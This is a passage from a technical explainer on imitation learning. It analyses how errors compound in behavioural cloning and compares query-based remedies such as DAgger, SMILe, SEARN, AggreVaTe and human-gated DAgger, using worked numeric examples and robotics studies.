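The simplest such sequence alternates between 0 and 1. A program that has learned to output the opposite of its input will, after one slip, go on alternating perfectly but out of phase. Every later item is wrong until a second slip happens to put it back in phase. If p_t is the probability that item t is wrong, then

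p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − ε) + (1 − p_{t−1})ε, starting from p_0 = 0.

The first term covers an earlier error that persists and the second a new slip. The solution is p_t = (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. With ε = 0.01, the probability of a wrong item is 1% at the first step, 9% at the tenth, 32% at the fiftieth and 43% at the hundredth. Adding up all T probabilities gives Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes:

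T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 28.7. If errors did not carry over, the expected number would be Tε = 1. The bound T²ε is 100, so it allows for the possibility that every item could be wrong.

The number of mistakes grows close to quadratically at first. Ten items contain about 0.5 mistakes on average and twenty contain about 1.9, nearly four times as many. The growth then slows because a second slip cancels the first, so the probability of a wrong item never exceeds one half. In a very long sequence, the program adds about one mistake for every two items, so the total grows in proportion to T.

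### When the bound is tight

Other tasks reach the bound exactly. Suppose a track forks at the start and one branch is a dead end, where every step costs 1. The expert always takes the correct branch. The clone takes the wrong one with probability εT but copies the expert perfectly everywhere else on the expert's route. Its errors all fall on one step in T, so its average error rate is ε. Its expected cost is

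(1 − εT) × J(π*) + εT × T = (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε.

Ross and colleagues cite an imitation example by Ross and Bagnell in which the clone's extra cost is T²ε if the expert's own cost is zero. With T = 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the clone has a 10% chance of failing at all 100 steps, so its expected cost is 10.

The bound is loose when mistakes are easy to repair. Duisterhof and colleagues compare walking across a wide, flat field with walking along a narrow mountain ridge. A walker may misstep equally often in both places, but the next step corrects the mistake on the field, while a misstep on the ridge may end in a fall. If a clone makes one mistake on average in a 1,000-step task and needs four steps to recover, the extra cost is about 4, whereas the bound for an error rate of 0.1% is 1,000.

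That calculation assumes that the clone can recover as quickly as the expert, which may not be true if the demonstrations contain no recoveries. A bound of uTε, which replaces one factor of T with the expert's loss u while recovering from an error, is guaranteed only if the learner has a low error rate on the states it reaches itself.

Setting T to the total number of decisions can also overstate the danger. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) recommends treating T as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can continue to have consequences. For example, a robot that works for 1,000 steps but gets a completely fresh start every 50 is doing 20 separate tasks, each with a bound of 50²ε, or 50,000ε in total. Treating the work as one long task would give 1,000,000ε.

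### Drift, coverage and weak learners

Behavioural cloning often works much better than its worst case. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, explain this by asking whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the demonstrations cover the states the learner will reach. They distinguish three regimes, using the example of a drone that learns to fly through a forest.

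In the *easy* regime, the policy class contains the expert's policy. With enough data, supervised learning can drive ε towards zero, and T²ε shrinks with it. The remedy is to collect more demonstrations and use a sufficiently flexible policy class.

In the *hard* regime, the policy class is too limited to contain the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. For example, a skilled pilot may never have pointed the drone at a trunk one metre away. However many ordinary flights the pilot records, ε stays above zero and the data don't show how to escape from that position. Spencer and colleagues conclude that quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can consult the expert again.

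The *Goldilocks* regime lies between these two. The learner still cannot represent the expert perfectly, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. If flying close to a trunk takes up 0.1% of the expert's steps and 1% of the learner's, the ratio for that state is 10. The learner's error rate on its own states is then at most Cε, and cloning satisfies

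J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε).

For T = 1,000, ε = 0.0005, u = 4 and C = 10, the first term is 20 and the second is 500. If the expert flew so cleanly that C rose to 1,000, the first term would be 2,000, and the second, quadratic term would give the tighter bound. Some clumsiness in the demonstrations can therefore help, as it did for the pilots who trained with random disturbances.

Spencer and colleagues also propose ALICE, a method that makes better use of such demonstrations by giving more weight to recorded states that the learner visits more often than the expert does. In the forest example, each close encounter with a trunk would count ten times, so a policy with limited capacity would devote more of it to handling those encounters correctly. Because the weights depend on where the learner goes, which changes as it learns, ALICE repeatedly runs the current policy in a simulator, updates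 the weights and retrains. If the estimated ratios of learner to expert visits are accurate, the performance gap between the learner and the expert grows only linearly with T, and the expert does not have to label anything new.

Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that they can only guess how common this middle regime is. On seven standard simulated control tasks, they found almost nothing for ALICE to improve. With 25 demonstrations per task, plain cloning nearly matched the expert on most of them. It scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 4,605 against 4,487 on HalfCheetah. The largest shortfall was on Ant, a four-legged robot, with 3,353 against 4,186, though both scores varied widely. They place these tasks in the easy regime, so success on them is weak evidence that cloning will avoid drift in a forest or on a road.

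### Signs of drift in practice

The typical warning sign is a policy that predicts the expert's actions well on demonstrations kept out of training but performs badly when it chooses the actions itself. Bagnell describes this pattern in the kart game. The cloned driver's held-out error was close to its training error, yet it left the road several times a lap however much data it was trained on. Overfitting, in which a policy memorises its training examples, would have produced a gap between the two errors.

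Small errors can grow when the policy's own actions influence its inputs. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns from a human driver and receives its own previous action as an input. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so copying the previous action gives a very low held-out error. But once the car brakes by mistake, that action becomes its next input, and it continues to brake.

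In a recent robotics experiment, predictions improved while the success rate fell. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldToken*, trained policies for a simulated kitchen robot and extended the input history from five steps to ten. The average held-out error fell from 0.138 to 0.132, but the success rate also fell, from 50.7% to 48.3%. Prediction improved on 20 of the 23 tasks, while success declined on 15. Both training runs showed the same overall pattern, although the drop in success is small and the experiment does not establish that drift caused it. Yang and colleagues point out that a recorded action may be only one of several good ones, so a policy with lower error does not necessarily choose better actions.

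Held-out error could still distinguish a policy trained on little data from one trained on a lot, but it was unreliable for choosing between closely matched policies. Yang and colleagues compared 50 policies of various sizes, trained on between 50 and 2,900 demonstrations per task, and found a rank correlation of −0.98 between error and success. A correlation of −1 would mean that a policy with lower error was always more successful.

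A policy can also reach the worst case of the T²ε bound when the robot stays where it started. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four types of policy to make a small robot arm pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, and tested them in 930 runs on the real arm. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position.

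The recordings began with a short wait before the demonstrator moved. Suppose a 500-step demonstration opens with 30 nearly identical images of a resting arm, and the policy holds still on all of them. It is wrong only on the last one, where the demonstrator starts to move, so its error rate is 1 in 500. On the robot, holding still leaves the image unchanged, so the policy keeps holding still until time runs out. With T = 500 and ε = 1/500, T²ε is 500, and the policy wastes practically all 500 steps.

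When Cowling cut the waiting period from the training recordings, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70. The room was also dimmer during the tests than during the recordings, which contributed to the failures. In brighter light, the policies trained with the wait started moving in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light.

The worst policy's held-out error was low partly because Cowling scored it over 24 predicted steps and the others over 50 or 100, and errors grow with distance into the future. But held-out error also failed to predict success for two policies scored over the same 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5, both pretrained on other data, had nearly equal errors of 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%. Among runs in which the arm started moving, the success rates were 71% and 73%. Error on held-out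 demonstrations could not measure the failure to start, because the demonstrator eventually moved in every one. These results all come from one task on one arm.

Cowling's study also shows that the choice of held-out measure matters. Some policies generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, and their training loss measures how well they remove noise. Over training, this loss on held-out demonstrations rose to between two and five times its starting value, while the error of the final actions stayed level or fell. Stopping training when the loss began to rise would have been far too early.

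Averaging a policy's error over a whole demonstration can hide mistakes at the moments that decide success. When a robot moves a bottle, many paths through the air are equally good, but the grasp has to be precise. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, compared 27 simulated policies and found a rank correlation of only −0.61 between ordinary held-out error and success. Among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the correlation was +0.90, so the more successful policies tended to have higher errors. The researchers then used a vision-language model to pick out the critical moments, counted errors only there and allowed for small differences in timing. The overall correlation strengthened to −0.87, and the correlation among those five policies became −0.70.

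It is easy to blame drift for too much when there are so many possible causes. Many robot policies predict a series of actions and carry out several before looking at the scene again. The usual justification is that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation.

In a simulated furniture task, the researchers first used a scripted expert whose actions depended only on the two most recent frames, which the policy could also see. With 100 demonstrations, the policy did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which fits the drift explanation. With 200 or more, it did best when it looked again after every or nearly every action, and further data changed little.

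They then gave the expert human habits, such as pauses of varying length and repeated attempts to line up a table leg. Two frames of memory are too few to record how long a pause has lasted or how many attempts have been made. The two-frame policy hovered over the leg, repeating sensible movements without ever grasping it. Three rounds of expert corrections reduced ordinary slips but did not cure this behaviour, whereas more memory did help. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies with 12 to 20 frames of memory that took a new observation after fewer than four actions succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. In Spencer and colleagues' terms, two frames of memory made the policy class too weak to contain the expert.

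To attribute a failure to drift, we need to know that the policy's error rate is low in states the expert visits and high in states the policy itself visits. Spencer and colleagues want imitation benchmarks to report the error rate on the policy's own states as standard. This rate cannot be calculated from demonstrations, because they do not record what the expert would have done in states that only the policy reaches.

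## Collecting the expert's labels on the learner's own states

One can obtain the missing labels by letting the learner act, recording the states it reaches, and asking what the expert would have done in each. Each question is called an *expert query*. But training on the new labels changes the policy, and the changed policy reaches different states that again have no labels. Between 2009 and 2011, researchers published four ways of handling this problem: forward training, SMILe, SEARN and DAgger.

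### One policy for every step

Ross and Bagnell proposed *forward training*, which uses a separate policy for each time step. The expert labels a sample of starting states, and π₁ learns from those labels. Then π₁ takes one step from many starting states, and π₂ learns from the expert's labels on the resulting states. Each later policy, up to π_T, learns from the expert's labels on the states reached by running all the earlier policies in order. Those states depend only on the earlier policies, which no longer change, so each policy trains on the same kind of states it will encounter in use. Apart from sampling error, its error rate in training is also its error rate in use.

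The drawback is that a kart lap of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another, and they can't drive a full lap until the last one is trained. Each policy also learns from scratch, even if the bend at step 700 looks just like the bend at step 200. Ross and colleagues conclude that the method is unusable for most real applications.

### Mixtures that replace the expert gradually

*SMILe* (stochastic mixing iterative learning), also by Ross and Bagnell, uses the same policy at every step but changes it only a little in each round. The policy is a mixture, and a random draw at every step determines which member acts. At the start, the expert is the only member. In each round, the expert labels the states the current mixture visits, and a new policy learns from these labels and takes over a small share of the expert's decisions.

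If each new policy takes over a share α of the expert's remaining decisions, the nth policy makes α(1 − α)^(n−1) of all decisions, and the expert makes (1 − α)^n after n rounds. With α = 0.1, the first policy makes 10% of the decisions, the second 9% and the third 8.1%, which leaves 72.9% for the expert. After 20 rounds, the expert still makes about 12%. One then removes the expert and scales up the other shares so that they sum to 1.

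The finished driver therefore still contains all its early versions. The first, an ordinary behavioural clone, has the largest share, about 11%. In a kart that steers five times a second, the clone chooses the steering about once every two seconds. Ross and colleagues warn that such a controller may be unstable because some members of the mixture are worse than others. On some classes of problems, SMILe's extra cost grows nearly in proportion to T, but the proof requires a step size α of order 1/T² and a number of rounds of order T² log T, which means millions of rounds for T = 1,000.

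*SEARN* is slightly older and comes from language processing. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, designed it for tasks such as labelling every word in a sentence, where a program makes a series of decisions and earlier decisions feed into later ones. The expert is a simple program that looks up the correct answers in the training data. SEARN mixes policies much as SMILe does, but each new policy learns from the costs of actions rather than from the expert's choices. At every state on a path, SEARN tries each possible action, lets the current mixture complete the sequence and records the final loss. An action's cost is its loss minus the best action's loss.

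This takes a lot of computation. For a handwritten word of eight letters, with 26 options for each letter, SEARN must complete the word 208 times per round. Daumé and colleagues therefore allow a shortcut that assumes the expert makes all the remaining decisions.

Their proof shows why the new policy's share, again called α, has to be small. If the new policy acts exactly once in a sequence, its measured cost accounts for the increase in loss. If it acts more than once, its first decision may lead to states where nobody has measured its cost, so the proof assumes the worst possible loss. The probability that it acts more than once is at most α²T²/2. Setting α = 1/T³ makes this probability negligible, but SEARN then needs 2T³ ln T rounds, or about 2,100 for an eight-letter word. Daumé and colleagues call these values pessimistic because a new policy usually agrees with the old one. In practice,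 they choose α by testing on separate data.

### DAgger

*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, accumulates data instead of policies. Each round produces a single new policy, trained on everything the expert has labelled so far. The algorithm of Ross and colleagues runs as follows:

```
D ← empty dataset
π̂₁ ← any policy in Π
for i = 1 to N:
    run the task for T steps; at each step
        with probability βᵢ, carry out the expert's action
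        otherwise, carry out the action of π̂ᵢ
    for every state s visited, record the expert's action π*(s)
    add all the pairs (s, π*(s)) to D
    π̂ᵢ₊₁ ← the policy in Π that best fits all of D
return the π̂ᵢ that agrees best with the expert on the states π̂ᵢ reaches
```

Suppose the expert drives the first lap and provides 1,000 labelled states. A clone trained on them drives the second lap and drifts towards the outer verge in the third bend. The expert labels that position "steer hard left". The kart does not do this, but the label goes into the dataset, and the next policy trains on 2,000 states that include a few near the verge. The data from the first lap stay in the dataset, so the new policy must still handle ordinary bends.

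The number βᵢ is the expert's share of the driving in round i. Setting β₁ = 1 means that the expert drives the whole first round, so no initial policy is needed. In the simplest version, β is zero in every later round. One can also reduce it gradually, for instance by halving it each round, so that the expert sometimes takes over from a poor early policy and steers back from states that a better policy would never visit.

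The theory requires the average of the βᵢ to approach zero, because the labels are supposed to come from the learner's own states. The chance that the expert acts at all during a lap is at most Tβᵢ, a limit that is informative only when βᵢ is below 1/T. With T = 1,000 and a share that halves each round, βᵢ first falls below 1/T in the eleventh round. The ten earlier rounds add a penalty to the theory's bound, but this penalty fades as the number of rounds grows.

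DAgger produces one deterministic policy, works for both continuous steering values and discrete actions, and can stop after any round. But the expert must label every step of every round, and the training set keeps growing. Twenty laps produce 20,000 labelled states, and retraining on the full set after each lap means processing 210,000 states in total.

### Proof of the uTε bound

Suppose a policy π disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that π itself visits. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then

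J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

To prove this, Ross and colleagues switch from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Let J_k be the expected total cost if the learner controls the first k steps and the expert controls the rest. J_0 is then the expert's cost J(π*), and J_T is the learner's cost J(π). The difference between them is the sum of T small changes:

J(π) − J(π*) = (J_1 − J_0) + (J_2 − J_1) + … + (J_T − J_{T−1}).

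1. Take one of these changes, J_k − J_{k−1}. In both cases the learner controls the first k − 1 steps, so the car arrives at step k in the same states with the same probabilities. These are the states that the learner reaches when it drives alone.
2. At step k, the learner acts in one case and the expert in the other. From step k + 1 onwards, the expert drives in both.
3. If the two choose the same action at step k, the costs are equal. If they differ, the learner's action adds at most u.
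4. Let ε_k be the probability that they differ at step k. Then J_k − J_{k−1} is at most uε_k, and adding up all T changes gives u(ε_1 + … + ε_T) = uTε.

The expert's takeover is hypothetical and is used only to measure the harm of each mistake. If the learner makes a second mistake while the expert would have been recovering from the first, the sum includes the second mistake at the step where it occurs.

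On a 1,000-step lap with u = 4, an error rate of 0.1% on the learner's own states adds at most 4 steps off the track. For cloning, the T²ε bound is 1,000 extra steps at the same error rate on the expert's states. The bound improves only if it is possible to recover from a mistake. On the narrow mountain ridge, u can be close to T, and the new bound is then no better than the old one.

### How online learning finds such a policy

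The proof holds for any policy, however it was trained, but it does not show how to find one with a low error rate on its own states. For this, Ross and colleagues turned to *online learning*, the study of decisions made in rounds against changing conditions. In round i, the learner commits to a policy π_i. It then receives a loss function ℓ_i, which assigns a loss to every policy, and incurs the loss ℓ_i(π_i). The loss functions may change arbitrarily between rounds, so the learner cannot hope to do well in absolute terms. Its *average regret* compares it with the best single policy in hindsight:

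γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min over π in Π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π).

A *no-regret* algorithm is one for which γ_N shrinks to zero, or below, as the number of rounds N grows.

To apply this to imitation, let ℓ_i(π) be the rate at which π disagrees with the expert on the states that π_i visited. Then ℓ_i(π_i) is the error rate of π_i on its own states, which is the ε that the uTε bound needs. Let ε_N be the lowest error rate that any single policy in Π achieves on the states from all N rounds together. By the definition of regret, the N policies have an average error rate of ε_N + γ_N on their own states. The best of them cannot be worse than the average, so at least one policy π̂ satisfies

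J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

For example, suppose five policies have error rates of 20%, 9%, 4%, 3% and 4% on their own states, an average of 8%. If the best single policy has an error rate of 3% on the pooled data, the regret is 5 percentage points. The theorem guarantees that at least one of the five has an error rate of at most 8%, and the fourth has an error rate of 3%.

DAgger's rule of refitting to all past data, known in online learning as *follow the leader*, does not always have low regret. Suppose a car on a straight road with barriers on both sides has only two policies, "always steer left" and "always steer right". If it always steers right, it spends nearly the whole drive at the right-hand edge, where the expert steers left. The data then favour "always steer left", which takes the car to the other edge, where the expert steers right. DAgger can alternate between the two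 policies indefinitely. Each policy is wrong in almost all of its own states, but either would be right in half of the pooled states, so the regret stays at about 50%.

The problem disappears if the policy can output any steering value from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and the loss is the squared difference from the expert's value. After one drive at each edge, the labels average to 0. The next policy goes straight, stays in the middle and agrees with the expert.

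Squared loss works here because it is *strongly convex* in the steering value. Its graph is a bowl with a single lowest point, and as the data accumulate, another round can move that point only slightly. For strongly convex losses, the average regret of follow the leader shrinks roughly as 1/N. About uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors, reduce the regret term to a constant number of extra steps.

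### What the guarantee assumes

The result therefore requires a strongly convex loss or another no-regret learning method. For arbitrary task costs, the loss must also be at least as large as the 0–1 loss, so that a small loss implies few disagreements with the expert. The policy class must contain a policy that fits the pooled data well; otherwise ε_N is large and the bound is of little use. The method also needs an expert who can label any state the learner reaches, including states the expert would never have reached.

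The ε in this bound may be much larger than the ε of plain cloning. A cloned policy only has to match the expert on the expert's own laps, while a policy trained with DAgger also has to match it on the verge, at odd angles and in other situations that poor early policies got into. A weighted sum of pixel colours may match the expert on ordinary laps but not in these other situations. Suppose T is 1,000 and cloning has an error rate of 0.01% on the expert's states, so T²ε is 100. If the best policy for the pooled data has an error rate of 3% and u is 4, uTε is 120, and DAgger has the worse bound. With these values of T and u, DAgger has the lower bound only if its error rate is less than 250 times that of cloning.

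The argument so far also assumes unlimited data in every round. With m laps in each of N rounds, sampling adds √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)) to the bound on the error rate, where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. For 20 rounds of one lap each and δ = 5%, this term is 0.55, so even with no training error and no regret, the kart could disagree with its expert more than half the time without violating the bound. Reducing the term to 0.001 would take about six million laps. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce the number of laps to the order of T log(T/δ), which is still far more than anyone drives in practice.

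### Neural networks and decision trees

The kart's controller satisfies the convexity assumption because it is a weighted sum fitted by squared loss with a small penalty on large weights. A neural network generally doesn't, because its loss isn't convex in the weights, even though it may be convex in the steering value the network outputs. Training on similar datasets can therefore produce quite different networks. Decision trees also change abruptly, since data from one more lap may be enough to change a tree's first test and everything below it.

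*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* extends the no-regret property to any "sufficiently stable" learner that trains on all the data at once. This may cover some networks and trees, but one would have to show that the particular training program is stable enough.

The uTε bound still holds for networks and trees, because its proof doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. One can run a finished network, ask the expert to label a fresh sample of the states it reaches, and put the measured error rate into the formula, with an allowance for sampling error. The regret inequality also still holds, since it is simple arithmetic. However, there is no longer a guarantee that more rounds will reduce the regret, though DAgger often works for networks anyway.

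Even with convex losses, the guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one picked at random for each run, but not to the last policy, which people are most likely to use. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) points out that the loss can vary unpredictably from one round to the next, and studies the conditions under which the policies converge. It is therefore safer to save every policy and compare them on the states each one visits.

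### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and handwriting recognition. All the policies were linear and tiny by today's standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they clearly show the effect of the new labels.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the kart can fall off the floating track at any point, and the game then puts it back in the centre. DAgger and SMILe each received one lap of data per round for 20 rounds. After five rounds, DAgger's driver almost never fell, and after 15 it no longer fell. SMILe's driver still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, partly because its random draws sometimes selected a bad action. Extra laps did not help the cloned driver because the expert's laps were nearly all alike.

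The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of every move. The learner saw only a description of the squares around Mario and decided five times a second which of four buttons to press. Stages averaged about 4,250 units in length, and DAgger's policy travelled about 3,000 units before dying, finishing or running out of time. It went further than the policies from SMILe and from SEARN, for which the researchers tried ten values of α.

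The cloned Mario often stood against an obstacle without jumping. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from one. DAgger's early policies got stuck in the same way, but the expert then labelled those states. Halving the expert's share, β, each round gave a distance of 3,030, slightly more than the 2,980 reached when the expert dropped out after the first round. Ross and colleagues suspect that without the expert's help, Mario spent so long in front of the same obstacles that the early data became repetitive. When the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round, the policy learned much more slowly and was still improving after 20 rounds.

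The handwriting task was to read about 6,600 words letter by letter. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, always the correct one during training, raised this to 83.6%. With DAgger, the classifier trained with its own previous guesses as input and reached 85.5%. There was less to gain here than in the games because only the 26 inputs encoding the previous guess depended on the learner, and the other 128 were pixels. SEARN did about as well as DAgger on this task even with α = 1, a setting that replaces the whole policy in every round and was unstable in Super Mario.

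### Weighing mistakes by their cost

DAgger counts every disagreement equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* illustrates the danger with a road beside a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert is easy to imitate because it goes straight from then on. A policy that drives off the cliff at step 10 of 1,000 and agrees with the expert at all other steps has an error rate of 0.1%. A policy that stays on the road but makes 50 harmless corrections a moment too early has an error rate of 5%. Judged by agreement, the policy that drives off the cliff is 50 times better. The uTε bound is still correct, but u is about 990 here, so the bound allows a loss of 990 steps.

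The same paper proposes *AggreVaTe* (aggregate values to imitate), which records what an action costs instead of whether it matches the expert's. Each run of the task produces one piece of data:

1. Pick a step t at random and let the learner drive until then.
2. Take an exploratory action, for example a random one.
3. Let the expert drive to the end, and add up the cost from step t onwards.
4. Store the state, the step, the action and this cost.

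As in DAgger, the data from all rounds stay in the dataset. The next policy learns to choose low-cost actions, for instance by predicting the cost of each action and taking the one with the lowest prediction. At the edge of the cliff, steering the wrong way has a cost of about 990 and steering away has a cost of zero, whereas an early correction on a safe stretch makes no difference. A policy that cannot choose correctly everywhere therefore does best to prioritize the edge.

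The guarantee has the same form as before, but without u:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + a term that vanishes as N grows.

Here ε_class is the average extra cost per decision of the best policy in Π, compared with always taking the lowest-cost action and then letting the expert continue. ε_regret is the average regret, now measured in costs. A disagreement with the expert adds to ε_class only the extra cost it causes, which ranges from zero for a harmless disagreement to the full cost of a fatal one.

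These data are hard to collect. Someone has to specify the true cost, which imitation learning normally avoids. On a 1,000-step lap, the expert drives about 500 steps on average to produce one cost estimate, whereas DAgger gets 1,000 labels from one lap. Taking random actions near a real cliff is also too dangerous. AggreVaTe is most practical when the expert is a program in a simulator, which can estimate the cost of every action without a human driving. The tree-extraction methods Q-DAgger and VIPER later also weighted mistakes by their cost.

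AggreVaTe can also fail if the expert is much better than any policy the learner can represent. Suppose two roads lead to the goal, a short one between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The recorded costs are lower for the short road because they are based on the expert driving the rest of the way, which it does without difficulty. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on the short road, the learner may take it anyway and eventually fall, although it could have driven the safe one. In its original form, SEARN instead measures costs by letting the current mixture finish the run, but in practice its users usually assumed that the expert would finish it.

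### Labelling without control of the vehicle

Outside games, mistakes can cause damage and human experts get tired. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) applied DAgger to a 420-gram drone that had to fly between trees using a single camera. As in Spencer and colleagues' forest example, the cloned policy flew closer to trees than the pilot ever had, and its training data had no examples of the sharp turns it then needed. In indoor tests, after three rounds of DAgger, the drone avoided all obstacles without help. In all, the system avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 km of flight.

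The pilot provided labels by moving a joystick while the drone followed its own policy. Because the pilot could not see the effect of a command, they often turned too far, and performance could fall quickly once the learner copied these exaggerated turns. The researchers therefore added a line to the video image that showed roughly where the current command would take the drone.

The pilot also had to respond to sudden movements that he hadn't caused, and his labels came late. To fix this, the team had him label the video after the flight, as it played at a third of its original speed.

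The remaining problem was crashes, because DAgger needs labels from wherever the learner goes, including the moments before it hits a tree. The pilot could take over or force a landing for safety, so the data covered only some of the states the policy would have reached. According to Ross and colleagues, the guarantee still holds if some learnable policy stays inside the region the pilot considers safe.

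When β is between zero and one, DAgger switches control at random between the human expert and the learner. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this switching feels to a human driver like a delay in the controls. People adapt to such a delay, often by overcorrecting, and the learner then copies the overcorrections. A higher β gives the driver more control but brings the method closer to plain cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a good value can be chosen in advance, and testing several on a real car is expensive and risky.

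In Kelly and colleagues' method, *human-gated* DAgger, the driver watches the learner and takes full control when it gets into trouble, then steers the car back to safety and hands back control. Only the driver's actions during these recoveries go into the dataset. The researchers compared the methods on a simulated two-lane road with parked cars about 30 metres apart. All policies started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels, and each of five further rounds added up to 2,000 more. Collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily with the human-gated version. Ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had more control. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay had spoiled the labels, but they did not test this separately.

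Human gating has a theoretical drawback. The expert provides no labels while the learner seems to be doing well, so the data can no longer be used to estimate the learner's error rate across all the states it visits. The method also works only if the expert can recognise danger and react in time.

The approach is still in use. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding robot trained this way and recommends using the rate of human interventions to judge whether more data are needed. This rate is not fully reliable, because operators may also intervene less when they are tired or have come to trust the robot.

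### Simulated experts and automatic calls for help

Fatigue limits how many labels an expert can give. At five decisions a second, labeling 20 kart laps takes more than an hour of continuous steering that has no effect on the kart. Gao and colleagues also point out that real-world attempts use equipment and energy, and often require a person to supervise them and reset the scene.

One remedy is to replace the human with a simulated expert. *DreamVLA* (Park, Rasyad and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to pick up objects, open a drawer and press a button. The expert is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to follow computer-generated human movements. It gets exact object positions from the simulator, while the learner gets only a camera image, its own joint readings and a written instruction.

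When the learner fails at a task, the program picks a random moment from the failed attempt and restores the simulator to that state. The expert then takes over and tries to finish the task. If it succeeds, the program adds its recovery to the dataset. The expert never has to label actions without being in control, and falls cause no damage because they happen in simulation.

Park and colleagues started with 200 expert runs and added 200 recoveries in each of three rounds. As a control, they trained another policy on 800 ordinary expert runs, so both had the same number of recordings. They then tested each policy 100 times per task:

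| Task | 800 ordinary expert runs | 200 expert runs and 600 recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0% | 54% |
| Walk to an object and pick it up | 0% | 18% |
| Open a drawer | 54% | 60% |
| Press a button | 57% | 69% |

In both picking tasks, quadrupling the number of ordinary runs from 200 to 800 produced no successes, so the recoveries must have contained something the ordinary runs lacked. The gain on the drawer is small enough that it could be due to chance. Unlike in DAgger, the expert acts from the restored state onwards, so only the first state of each recovery is the learner's own. If the expert cannot recover from a state, that attempt adds nothing to the data, even though such states may be the most important to avoid. Park and colleagues have not yet tried the trained policies on a real robot.

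A physical robot cannot return to an earlier state on command, so a human still has to help. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) relieves this person of deciding when to step in. A separately trained model uses camera images to estimate how far the task has progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls for help if the estimate drops sharply, as when an object slips from the gripper, or stops rising for some time. The human then takes over for the rest of the attempt, and these actions go into the dataset. Because the estimate is based on task progress and not the policy's inner workings, the same settings can stay in place while the policy changes.

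On a real robot arm, two rounds of such corrections raised the success rate on all four tasks: from 65% to 80% for stacking blocks, 20% to 40% for putting a marker in a cup, 35% to 45% for moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, and 75% to 90% for emptying a basket. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the rise from 65% to 80% means 16 successes instead of 13. The robot still asks for help only after something has begun to go wrong, and it may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the alarm goes off. Li and colleagues therefore consider the method of limited use where the risks are high or a failure is hard to undo.

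## Deciding when queries to the expert are worth their cost

A driver could spend an hour labelling a learner's laps or recording more of their own. To choose, we need to know how well each method does with the same number of runs, n. We can't compare them using the T²ε bound for cloning and the uTε bound for DAgger, because the two error rates are measured on different states and neither bound includes the number of runs needed to reach a given ε. Researchers have worked out much of this since 2020, and the reasons for using queries are now different from those of 2011.

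### A limit that queries cannot lift

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which the learner may choose a different action for each state at each step. If the expert is deterministic, a clone in this setting is a lookup table that copies the expert's action wherever the demonstrations show one and guesses everywhere else.

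Such a table can be wrong only in states that are missing from the demonstrations. Suppose the expert visits a state at step t with probability p. All n demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected error rate at that step. This product never exceeds 1/n, because the demonstrations rarely miss common states and very rare states add little to the error. Summing over all states gives ε ≤ |S|/n, and the T²ε bound becomes |S|T²/n. With 50 states, T = 100 and 50,000 demonstrations, the clone's excess cost is at most about 10, out of a maximum of 100.

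Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that no learner can improve on |S|T²/n by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This includes learners that act for n runs themselves and query the expert in every state they reach. After n runs, some states are still unvisited, and the learner has no data on what the expert would do there or where the actions lead. In the tasks constructed for the proof, a wrong action in such a state is very hard to recover from. The recovery cost u is then close to T, so the result is consistent with DAgger's bound.

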